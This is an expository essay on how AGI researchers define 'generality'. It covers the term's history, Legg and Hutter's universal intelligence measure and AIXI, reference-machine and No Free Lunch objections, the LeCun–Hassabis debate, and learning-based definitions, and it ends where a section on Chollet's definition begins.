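# Generality as a Criterion for Artificial General Intelligence, and What a Realistic Basic Model Must Handle

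## What "general" means in AGI, and what a basic model is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can deal with many different kinds of problem, including kinds its makers did not foresee. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, which does one job or a fixed set of jobs. The field has no agreed definition of AGI, so people who want to build it must decide early on what the system must be able to do, how much of that a first working model needs, and whether a limited early model is a step towards the goal or just another narrow program. Their answers depend largely on what they take "general" to mean.

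### Narrow and general systems

Narrow AI includes programs that play chess, diagnose illness, drive cars or prove theorems. These examples come from Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that put the term AGI into circulation. These programs can be extremely good at their speciality but cope badly with change. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, notes that after even a small change in the context or the instructions, a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did. Humans mostly adjust by themselves and carry over what they learned in one setting to the next.

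A task is a piece of work with some standard of success, such as winning a game or translating a letter. An environment is whatever a system acts on and receives observations from, including the rules that determine how those surroundings respond. A chess program's environment is the board, the opponent and the rules of chess. A household robot's environment includes the kitchen, everything and everyone in it, and the physics that governs them. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that chess is predictable by comparison, since every situation is an arrangement of a few precisely specified pieces.

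Performance is how well a system does on a given task. Generality is the range of different tasks or environments in which it succeeds or can learn to succeed. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from Google DeepMind, calls these depth and breadth and puts them on separate axes of a chart. The chart places IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in the narrow column, at the level of the top one percent of skilled adults. It places the 2023 version of ChatGPT in the general column, at the lowest level above "no AI".

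The two axes are not quite as separate as they look on the chart. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so measuring generality requires choosing that level first. A system that is mediocre at many tasks looks very general if the target is low and less general if the target is raised, even though the system hasn't changed.

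An average does away with the bar. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance over a whole range of tasks. For a finite list of tasks this comes to

generality = Σ Q(t) × f(t)

where f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. They also show what the average conceals. Two systems can have the same mean score while one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, and nobody would call those two equivalent. So they want to know as well how success falls off as tasks get harder.

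Their larger claim is that one can pursue breadth without believing in a hidden trait called intelligence or settling on a fixed list of important tasks. To illustrate, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for all three sports, and it does well. The second trains only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds nothing that fits all three games. The example is a stronger argument against the hidden trait than against the fixed list. The successful robot can play polo because its engineer included polo in the range of tasks from the start, and somebody had to choose that range. The formula has the same problem, since its weights Q(t) come from a person's judgement about which tasks matter.

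### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned of arms races in which machines do the designing, manufacturing and fighting. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems at least roughly as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He cared that they could replace people at running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, and he did not require them to copy the brain or be conscious.

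Hardly anyone picked the phrase up, and it later came into use again independently. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI", which he knew was too provocative. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better, and it became the title of Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial general intelligence* (2007). Someone pointed out Gubrud's paper to him a few years later.

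One rejected name was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using for much the same idea. Its opposite is "weak AI", which Goertzel thought was an odd name for Deep Blue, because the program plays strong chess. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General" avoided both problems and echoed the psychologists' term "general intelligence", the common factor that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel still called "general" problematic, because no real system will ever be totally general.

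The editors wanted to mark off a research programme as well as a kind of machine. Most AI work of the time assumed that solving well-defined subproblems one by one would add up to a thinking machine. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this much less true than people believed, because the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole. The history of computer chess gives their view some support. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors thought a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good expected a grandmaster program to bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. Chess programs later overtook the best players without becoming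 generally intelligent. Newell's group had allowed for this possibility, writing that there might be some trick to chess that resembles human thought as little as a wheel resembles a leg.

### A target for builders and a test of arrival

People use a criterion of generality both to decide what to build into a planned system and to judge whether a finished system counts as AGI. A criterion that works well for one of these purposes may be useless for the other.

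Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has worked on AGI since before it had that name. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, he distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets a project's goal. He borrows four requirements for a good working definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, simplicity and fruitfulness. Fruitfulness matters most to a designer because a fruitful definition gives grounds for choosing which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. Wang warns that if a project's members base some decisions on one reading of "intelligence" and others on an incompatible one, no technical fix can repair the resulting fault.

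The clearest example of the other job is OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the companies' agreements made commercial rights depend on its arrival. The charter's wording was too loose for that purpose. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a press report that a 2023 agreement set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new procedure in which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Willison takes this to be the end of the AGI clause.

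An accountant can check a profit figure, but it doesn't help an engineer decide whether the system needs a long-term memory. "Able to learn from its environment" is a real design requirement, though two experts on a panel could argue for years about whether a system meets it.

Builders who aim to pass a test for AGI may also find a shortcut that passes it without achieving general intelligence. MIRI gives the example of self-driving cars. A researcher in the 1960s might well have seen a car that drove itself through traffic as proof of AGI, but Google's engineers built one partly by mapping almost every road in advance.

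Goertzel (2014) thought that testing for the arrival of human-level AGI might be relatively straightforward, for instance by checking whether a robot can graduate from a university, but that measures of partial progress were contentious. This is a problem for design, because builders most need to measure partial progress. His confidence about testing for arrival now looks misplaced too. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested it against five families of definitions, and only the family that measures task performance supported it. He did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, but the results differ mainly because each family measures something different, which newer evidence would not change. Companies still make such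 claims. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra.

### What AGI researchers broadly agree on

Goertzel's 2023 paper lists points on which he finds reasonably broad agreement. The list is an insider's summary rather than a survey, though few of its points are unusual. A generally intelligent system can pursue a variety of goals in a variety of environments. It can handle situations very different from those its creators anticipated, and it can apply what it learned from one problem to another. People associate general intelligence with many abilities, including reasoning, planning, learning, creativity and the use of language. Humans have more general intelligence than other animals seem to, and more than the AI programs of 2023 had, but they are unlikely to have the maximum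 possible.

Unlimited generality is probably out of reach with realistic resources. Any real system will learn some things much more efficiently than others, and some tasks unacceptably slowly. Every real general intelligence is therefore biased towards certain goals and environments.

Humans, too, are better at some kinds of problems than others. Pennachin and Goertzel note that most people are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. People have specialised circuitry for faces, speech and other people's motives, but for much else they rely on slow tools such as mathematics. In principle, they can still solve those problems. Wang applies the same criterion in his online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), where he quotes an earlier statement that an AGI need not solve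 every problem but should have "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience".

Some researchers think the word "general" should be dropped. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports an exchange in which LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain has the kind of architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The two men agree that human intelligence has limits but disagree about whether "general" is a fair word for it. A designer can accept both positions as long as the specification doesn't require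 the system to succeed at everything.

### Basic, realistic and incremental

A basic model is the simplest system that its designer would still call generally intelligent. The term has no settled technical meaning, and designers with different ideas of generality will disagree about which systems qualify. A basic model may be slow and clumsy and have little knowledge, but it must have whatever its designer thinks makes a system general.

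A realistic model can run with finite computing power, memory, time and data, in a world it only partly observes. This excludes some famous theoretical designs, including mathematical ideals of intelligence that assume unlimited computation. Pennachin and Goertzel use a related term, "efficient intelligence", for how much a system achieves with severely limited resources. On an imagined machine IQ test, a program that scores 500 using 5,000 computers is more intelligent but less efficient than one that scores 100 using a single computer.

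An incremental version is a working but limited system that its builders mean to extend step by step towards the full target system. It need not be a basic model yet. For example, a program that learns well but only in simulated rooms might be an incremental version of a household robot, and its designer could still deny that it is general. Wang's introduction describes three routes to AGI. One is to develop separate functions and connect them afterwards. Another is to design the whole architecture first and then fill in the modules. The third, which he calls unified, is to start from a core system that uses a single technique and then augment it. Step-by-step extension is most explicit in this third route, which depends almost entirely on whether the core can support the extensions.

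### Four test cases

Definitions of generality are easier to judge against particular systems. Four will do, three of them imaginary or idealised:

- The chess program plays better than any human and does nothing else.
- The fixed expert does ten thousand different tasks at the level of a human expert. It learns nothing after its training ends, so a task outside the ten thousand stays outside.
- The simple learner masters new easy tasks wherever it is put. In a maze it finds the way out, and with a latched box it works out the latch. It has no language and never gets as far as anything hard.
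- The adult is an ordinary grown person, with language, a stock of everyday knowledge, a few real skills and the ability to pick up more.

Systems similar to the fixed expert appear in the literature. MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs, and argued that it would not be generally intelligent because it would not necessarily solve unfamiliar problems or carry learning from one field to another. Goertzel described the language models of 2023 as "closed-scope" systems, narrow in principle but with a scope so much broader than any one person's that users could easily overlook its limits.

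The four are hard to rank by generality. Counting tasks favours the fixed expert, but the count depends on how the work is divided. Ten thousand tasks might be ten thousand trades or ten thousand kinds of form. A weighted average of the kind Dhar and colleagues propose depends on the weights. The fixed expert scores close to 1 if all the weight is on the ten thousand tasks, but may score close to 0 if it is all on easy tasks that nobody had thought of when the training ended. The simple learner does well on those easy tasks.

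The timing of a test also matters, because a first attempt measures what a system can already do, while a test after a month of practice also reflects what it can learn. Researchers disagree about how much each should count. Wang defines intelligence as a kind of adaptation. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to him, proposes giving task success a slightly larger role, partly because that is closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality, whatever a system can already do.

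Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) argue in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that when resources are limited, generality has to mean comprehensive success up to some level of difficulty, and they measure it separately from capability. The simple learner could then be very general but not at all capable, a combination that the ordinary terms "more intelligent" and "less intelligent" can't describe. Similarly, Goertzel remarks that psychologists have no clear way to settle whether cats or dogs are smarter.

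The adult is also an awkward standard for generality. MIRI doubts that any one person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of important jobs, though an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them after a lifetime of training. How the adult compares with the chess program depends on the task. LeCun cites chess as evidence that people are limited, since they lack the memory to search through many lines of play, while Hassabis responds that people invented the game.

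## Generality as success in every environment

The widest criterion of generality counts every environment that a computer could simulate, rather than a list of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter surveyed expert definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into one idea, that intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. An agent here is any system that acts. They then turned the idea into a formula, building on Hutter's earlier description of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. They wanted a single scale for flies, dogs, people, chatbots and machines not yet built.

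### Actions, observations and rewards

In each cycle of interaction, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action, which it may base on everything that has happened so far. The reward takes the place of instructions. Dog trainers use treats because they can't explain a trick to a dog in words, and Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that a machine understands language either. The agent always aims to collect reward, but different environments reward different things, so this one aim covers any task that somebody can score.

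One example is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess 1 every time. But if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time and one head only 18%. An agent that always guesses 1 does well in the first environment but badly in the second, whereas an agent that keeps count will notice the change after some rounds and switch to 2.

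The success of an agent π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is its expected total reward. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The usual alternative is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but this builds in a planning horizon. If a reward's weight falls by 5% with each cycle of delay, an agent has little reason to look more than about 20 cycles ahead, and for any horizon there is some task that needs a longer one.

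Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that this set-up assumes a sharp boundary between agent and surroundings and goals that are already in place, although an intelligent being first has to work out what its problems are. The assumption about goals matters to a designer because somebody has to decide what earns reward. Legg and Hutter concede that the universe has no built-in reward, and that a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world. Weinbaum and Veitas also claim that the definition leaves out environments that contain other intelligent agents. This claim is too strong, because an environment's response may depend on the whole history of the interaction. The environment can therefore include an opponent that adapts to the agent, provided a computer could simulate that opponent.

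### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

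To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, written K. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on one chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a very low K, because a short loop prints it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, since no much shorter program will reproduce it. The K of an environment is the length of its shortest description as a program, and every additional bit halves the environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

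Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the computable environments.

Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent has to alternate between the buttons to get a reward, and the third is chess. The complexities and rewards below are made-up numbers that keep the arithmetic short (a real description of chess would take far more than 10 bits). The agents are the chess program and the simple learner from the four test cases.

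| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alternate buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |

The chess program scores 1/1024, or about 0.001. The simple learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.325, over 300 times as much. With equal weights, the chess program would average 0.33 and the simple learner 0.57, so most of the gap comes from the weighting.

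K measures how hard an environment is to describe, not how hard it is to succeed in. A very complex environment might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity because they want to reward agents for preferring simple hypotheses about their environment.

They also use a series of simple agents to show which abilities raise the score. The most basic keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation. It beats an agent that acts at random, but it can't learn to alternate between two actions, because that requires remembering its own last move. A version that remembers two steps back can learn this. Both fail on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward every cycle, climbing gives none, and sliding down afterwards gives about five times the reward of two cycles of rest. An agent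 that adds up its next two expected rewards will climb. This is probably the most useful part of the theory for a designer, because it shows that memory and planning are needed without assuming so at the start.

### AIXI, and why nobody can run it

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on this measure. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K), and adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis fits what has happened so far. It then works out how likely each possible future course of the interaction is and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. It needs no task-specific programming.

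No computer can calculate K in general, because that would require trying all the shorter programs, and some of them run for ever without producing anything. No general method can tell in advance which programs will stop. Since the weights in the formula depend on K, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score either. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were available, calculating expected future rewards would be infeasible in practice.

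For some quantities that no program can compute, a program can still produce guesses that eventually settle near the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have settled. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that standard AIXI cannot be approximated even in this way. One obstacle is ties between actions, because no finite calculation can establish that two actions have exactly the same value. Another is that the standard formula for an action's value assumes that the agent survives for ever. Leike and Hutter avoid both problems by rewriting the formula and accepting an agent that comes within a small margin of the best, which can be approximated. In their view, an ideal that could not be approximated would be useless as a guide to practical research. The near-optimal version is still far from realistic, because there is no limit on how long the guesses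 take to settle.

Legg and Hutter deliberately excluded the agent's use of computing resources from their formula. They argue that a definition needn't mention limits on computation if those limits are unavoidable, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that people wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. They would therefore accept an absurdly large table of precomputed answers as intelligent if it worked in a wide range of environments. They still call efficiency a key goal of AI research, and they note that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from past data.

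This is a reasonable position on what intelligence means, but it makes the measure incomplete as a guide to design. A designer who needs a realistic model also has to account for the agent's computing resources, as Pennachin and Goertzel do with their "efficient intelligence". Legg and Hutter suggest that a practical test could replace K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, as an existing test of letter sequences does. That measure would account for the computation needed to run the environments, but not the computation needed to run the agent.

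### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the reference machine. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a translating program, so changing machines changes K by at most the length of that program. Legg and Hutter expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor if the machines were simple. But each extra bit in K halves an environment's weight, so 10 extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Suppose that in the toy case a second machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess has a K of 2 and the single rewarding button a K of 10. The chess program now scores 0.25 and the simple learner about 0.10, which reverses their order even though neither agent has changed.

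Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any policy a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their construction puts nearly all the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. An AIXI that starts with those weights will stick to the policy unless its expected future reward is already close to zero. Since it never deviates, it never learns that deviating would not end its rewards. If the policy predicts only one bit in three correctly, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than guessing at random.

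Pure prediction doesn't have this weakness. An agent learns only about the actions it tries, but a pure predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so a bad starting assumption causes a limited number of errors.

Leike and Hutter say that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and the theorems don't show that a sensible choice of machine would rank "do nothing" highest. But a sensible choice is hard to define. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they simulate one another, and it failed because no stable ranking exists. Another option is to require that the machine be easy to translate to and from a standard one, but then the standard has to be chosen. This requirement may not exclude the bad cases either. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a machine that punishes all deviation from a favoured policy until expected reward drops to a thousandth needs only about 10 extra bits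 to imitate an ordinary machine. The reverse translation can also be short if the favoured policy is as simple as doing nothing.

Legg and Hutter may still be right that natural machines would broadly agree, but nobody has proved it. Their 2007 claim that the measure depends on no subjective criteria does not hold up, and Hutter calls AIXI a "relative theory" in the later paper, which he co-wrote.

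### What No Free Lunch proves

The No Free Lunch theorem is the usual mathematical argument against generality of any kind. The version for learning assumes a finite set of inputs, each labeled 0 or 1 by a hidden rule. A learner sees the labels of some inputs and guesses the others. Averaged over all possible rules, weighted equally, every learner has an expected error of one half on the inputs it has not seen. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives nearly the same theorem but omits the restriction to unseen inputs, which is essential because a learner can memorize the labels it has seen. David Wolpert and William Macready published a related theorem in 1997 about methods that search for the best value of a function.

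Four inputs are enough to see why it holds. Let A and B both have the label 0, and let a learner guess C and D. A copier expects more of the same and guesses 0 for both. A contrarian guesses 1 for both. Four rules fit what they have seen:

| True labels of C and D | Copier's correct guesses | Contrarian's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |

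Each averages one correct guess out of two. Any other way of guessing gives the same average, and so does any other pair of labels for A and B.

The position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which Yann LeCun co-wrote, uses the theorem to argue that nothing can be general. It takes the theorem to mean that no single general-purpose learning method works best for every problem, and it concludes that any definition whose scope is literally everything computable is "not feasible". This goes further than the theorem, which depends on the equal weights. If the rule "all labels are the same" in the table above has a probability of one half, and the other three rules have one sixth each, the copier averages 1.33 correct guesses and the contrarian 0.67.

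Legg and Hutter had already replied in 2007 that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they do not weight environments equally. Equal weights would also describe a very strange world. With 1,000 inputs there are 2^1000 possible rules, and fewer than one in 2^100 of them has a description shorter than 900 bits. Nearly all the rest are indistinguishable from coin tosses. In a world drawn that way, past experience would not help predict anything. The real world, by contrast, has stable objects, repeated patterns and physical laws.

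A learner still has to assume something about its world to do better than chance. The assumption may be very broad, such as that short descriptions are more likely to be true, but a learner that makes it will do worse than other learners in a world where it is false. Choosing a reference machine raises the same problem, because the choice determines which descriptions count as short. According to The Decoder, Hassabis had this theorem in mind when he conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree. This is compatible with a single system that learns well wherever the world is regular.

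Goldfeder and colleagues have a second argument, which they present as a restatement of the theorem. A system has finite energy. If it spreads that energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set will outperform it. This would be right if a system had to prepare for every task in advance and preparing for one did not help with another. But a learner puts its effort into the tasks it meets, and what it knows about counting helps with shopping, surveying and card games. The argument does give a good reason to expect that a specialist will often beat a generalist with the same energy at the specialist's own task, which is a limit on performance that designers should plan for.

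### Whether humans are general

If people are not general, they can't serve as proof that generality is possible or as a standard for it. Goldfeder and colleagues set out the case that LeCun had argued in public in his exchange with Hassabis. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution tuned people to the skills they needed to survive in the physical world. Walking feels easy and chess feels hard, yet computers found chess much the easier of the two, a pattern that researchers call Moravec's paradox.
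2. An average educated adult can do a wide range of things but can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven, so ordinary human breadth isn't generality.
3. People can specialise, but they specialise well only within the range that evolution prepared them for. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is bad at chess compared with programs that are not particularly difficult to write. Many animals can also do things that people can't do well, such as echolocation.
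4. People overlook all this because they can't perceive their own blind spots and because they measure ability against other people.
5. Human intelligence is therefore not "general in any meaningful way", and definitions of AGI that treat it as the model of generality contradict themselves.

Premise 1 is widely accepted, and premise 4 is plausible. Premises 2 and 3 are the weak ones because they treat evidence about performance as evidence about range. Carlsen loses to computers, but he and millions of weaker players have learned a game that no ancestor needed for survival. Whether chess falls within the human range depends on the standard for success. People can play a competent game, but they can't match the best machine at chess or at a growing list of other things. The argument therefore shows that humans are not general at the level of the best possible performance, but few people had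 claimed they were.

Their description of human ability as adaptation within the range of tasks "we evolved to address" is also hard to reconcile with medicine, advanced mathematics and plumbing, which they themselves mention as human specialities. Hassabis had pointed out that people invented chess, and according to the brokerage Webull he also cited science and modern engineering as signs of breadth in a species that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun's side can answer that these activities reuse old abilities such as planning and spatial reasoning. They surely do, but reusing old abilities on new problems is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

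The main reply that Goldfeder and colleagues report is Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence, which Elon Musk has also defended. On this view the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused the two. They use "universal intelligence" to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, while Hassabis seems to use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given the resources. They argue that humans are capable of neither. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they consider far from obvious, a brain with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

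Neither side's theoretical argument settles much. The Turing-machine point doesn't separate general systems from narrow ones, because the computer that runs the chess program is also a universal machine if it has enough memory. A machine that can execute any program can't necessarily discover the right one from experience. A designer who wants a realistic model also can't assume unlimited time and memory.

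The "tiny sliver" argument has a different weakness, because it applies to every physical system. Storing an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for every combination of 60 binary inputs takes 2^60 bits, or about 144 petabytes, and nearly all such tables have no regularity that would allow a shorter description. No brain or computer can learn many of them, so humans' inability to do so isn't evidence that humans are especially specialised. Comparing humans with other real systems is more informative. People learn far more kinds of task than chimpanzees do, and that difference needs an explanation whatever it is called. LeCun and his co-authors prefer to talk about adaptability, and they base their alternative goal for the field on it.

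### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

From the same difficulties, Majumdar draws the more formal conclusion that "this system is AGI" has no meaning until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, a probability distribution over that family, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. His definition sets nine requirements relative to these specifications, including breadth, learning within a task, transfer between tasks, robustness and the use of tools. He then offers theorems, of widely varying quality, meant to show that generality is relative, fragile and impossible to certify.

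The proof that generality is relative uses an agent that does better on one task than on another, with the pass mark set between its two scores. The agent counts as general if all the weight is on the task it does better, but not if all the weight is on the other. The theorem is correct but close to trivial, because it shows only that a weighted average depends on its weights.

The fragility theorem is supposed to show that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy generality. The proof adds to the mix a task that the agent fails, and this task's share has to be larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the agent currently fails on 1%, a shift of less than four percentage points cannot push it over the limit. A tiny change is enough only if the agent's failure rate was already almost at the limit.

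A third result shows that an agent's average score on n practice tasks differs from its true average over the whole distribution by at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information about the practice tasks the trained agent retains. With 100 tasks, the bound is 0.1 when I is 0.5 and 0.02 when I is 0.02. A smaller I therefore makes the practice score more trustworthy. Majumdar draws the opposite conclusion, that observed gains are unreliable evidence when I is small.

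Another theorem, for finite lists of tasks, equates an agent's lowest average score over all possible weightings with its score on its worst task. This is true, but it doesn't support the corollary that no verdict can be independent of the distribution, because an agent that passes every task on the list passes under every weighting. The fixed expert does this on its ten thousand tasks. The theorem against universal robustness has an error in its proof. The proof shows that the chance of holding up under some disturbance is below 1, then treats it as below the required level, which follows only if the definition tolerates no failures.

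Majumdar's most ambitious claim is that no computable procedure can certify AGI, so a system could never verify its own generality or a successor's. He derives this from Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. The theorem depends on programs that may run forever, but his agents have fixed limits on time and memory. If the list of tasks is finite, an evaluator could in principle run every case to the end and check the results. Certification might still be impossible for an infinite family of tasks, but proving that would require a different argument.

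The requirement to state the tasks, their weights, the measure and the budget matters most, and it follows from the definition without most of the theorems. Leike and Hutter's result on reference machines supports it better than those theorems do, because it shows that even a measure designed to include every computable environment depends on somebody's choice of weights. This doesn't make all choices equally good, since a designer can defend a broad mix of tasks from a regular world much more easily than a mix built around one favourite task.

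### Verdicts on the four test cases

Universal intelligence gives fairly clear rankings for the simpler cases, provided the reference machine has no specialities built in:

- The chess program scores very low. Legg and Hutter reach this verdict on Deep Blue, which earns a high reward in one complex environment with a tiny weight and fails to exploit even trivial regularities elsewhere.
- The fixed expert probably scores low as well, which is less obvious. Ten thousand equally complex tasks together weigh only as much as one task whose description is about 13 bits shorter. If the ten thousand are things like law and surgery, a handful of very simple environments outweighs them all, and the fixed expert can't learn those if they were not in its training.
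- The simple learner scores higher than either. Legg and Hutter rank even their basic table-keeping agent above Deep Blue, and a learner that can find its way out of a maze needs more memory and foresight than that agent has.
- The adult should do well in very simple environments, but Legg and Hutter decline to say how well in complex ones. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they suggest that a person's score might not be that high compared with some learning algorithms.

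The simple learner ranks above the fixed expert because simple environments get most of the weight, and in those an agent gets a lot of credit for being able to learn and little for expertise. This ranking will seem wrong to anyone who wants useful work done, since only the fixed expert could run a hospital.

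## Generality as the ability to learn new tasks

Under Legg and Hutter's measure, learning raises an agent's score only by helping it collect reward. Other researchers make learning itself the criterion. They consider a system general if it can learn new skills, however few it has now.

### Acquiring knowledge and having it

Peter Voss stated this view early, while he was building a prototype AGI. His chapter *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) defined general intelligence as the domain-independent skills an entity needs to learn about a wide range of fields. A large stock of knowledge doesn't qualify. The learning must be cumulative and serve goals that can change. It must also be autonomous, which includes exploring and experimenting without a teacher.

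Voss treated generality as a matter of degree, running from hard-wired responses, through the flexibility of a dog, to human learning. He also thought that designing for generality could weaken performance on a particular task. Other things being equal, Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its makers had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and make medical diagnoses. He predicted that much of the work then going into huge knowledge bases and hand-coded skills would be wasted, because an AGI could learn most of those facts and skills itself. Language models support his prediction about hand-coding, but they get most of their knowledge from vast amounts of text before anyone uses them, whereas Voss had imagined a system that explores.

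In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By "insufficient" he means that the system has finite capacity, and that problems can arrive at any moment, may have deadlines, and can be about anything. Such a system can't store every answer in advance or wait until it has computed the best one, so it has to guess from past experience and revise its guesses later. AIXI doesn't meet this definition because it needs unlimited computation, nor does the table of precomputed answers that Legg and Hutter would accept as intelligent, because it never adapts.

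In his online introduction, Wang lists several readings of the "general" in AGI. The one that fits his own reasoning system, NARS, is that the system can try to solve every problem it can represent. He reports that critics find this reading vague, because nobody has fully formalised it, and unintuitive, because such systems don't behave like people. The vagueness matters more to a designer, because a system that tries everything and achieves very little would still satisfy the definition.

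In a deliberately provocative 2025 overview of the field, Michael Timothy Bennett also understands intelligence as adaptation but sets a higher bar for AGI, which he describes as an artificial scientist. A scientist has to choose what to investigate, use experiments to tell causes from coincidences, and decide when to stop exploring and use what is already known. This sets a recognisable level of achievement for open-ended adaptation. Many ordinary adults may not reach it, unless everyday troubleshooting, such as finding out why a car won't start, counts as science.

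### Skill and intelligence in Chollet's definition

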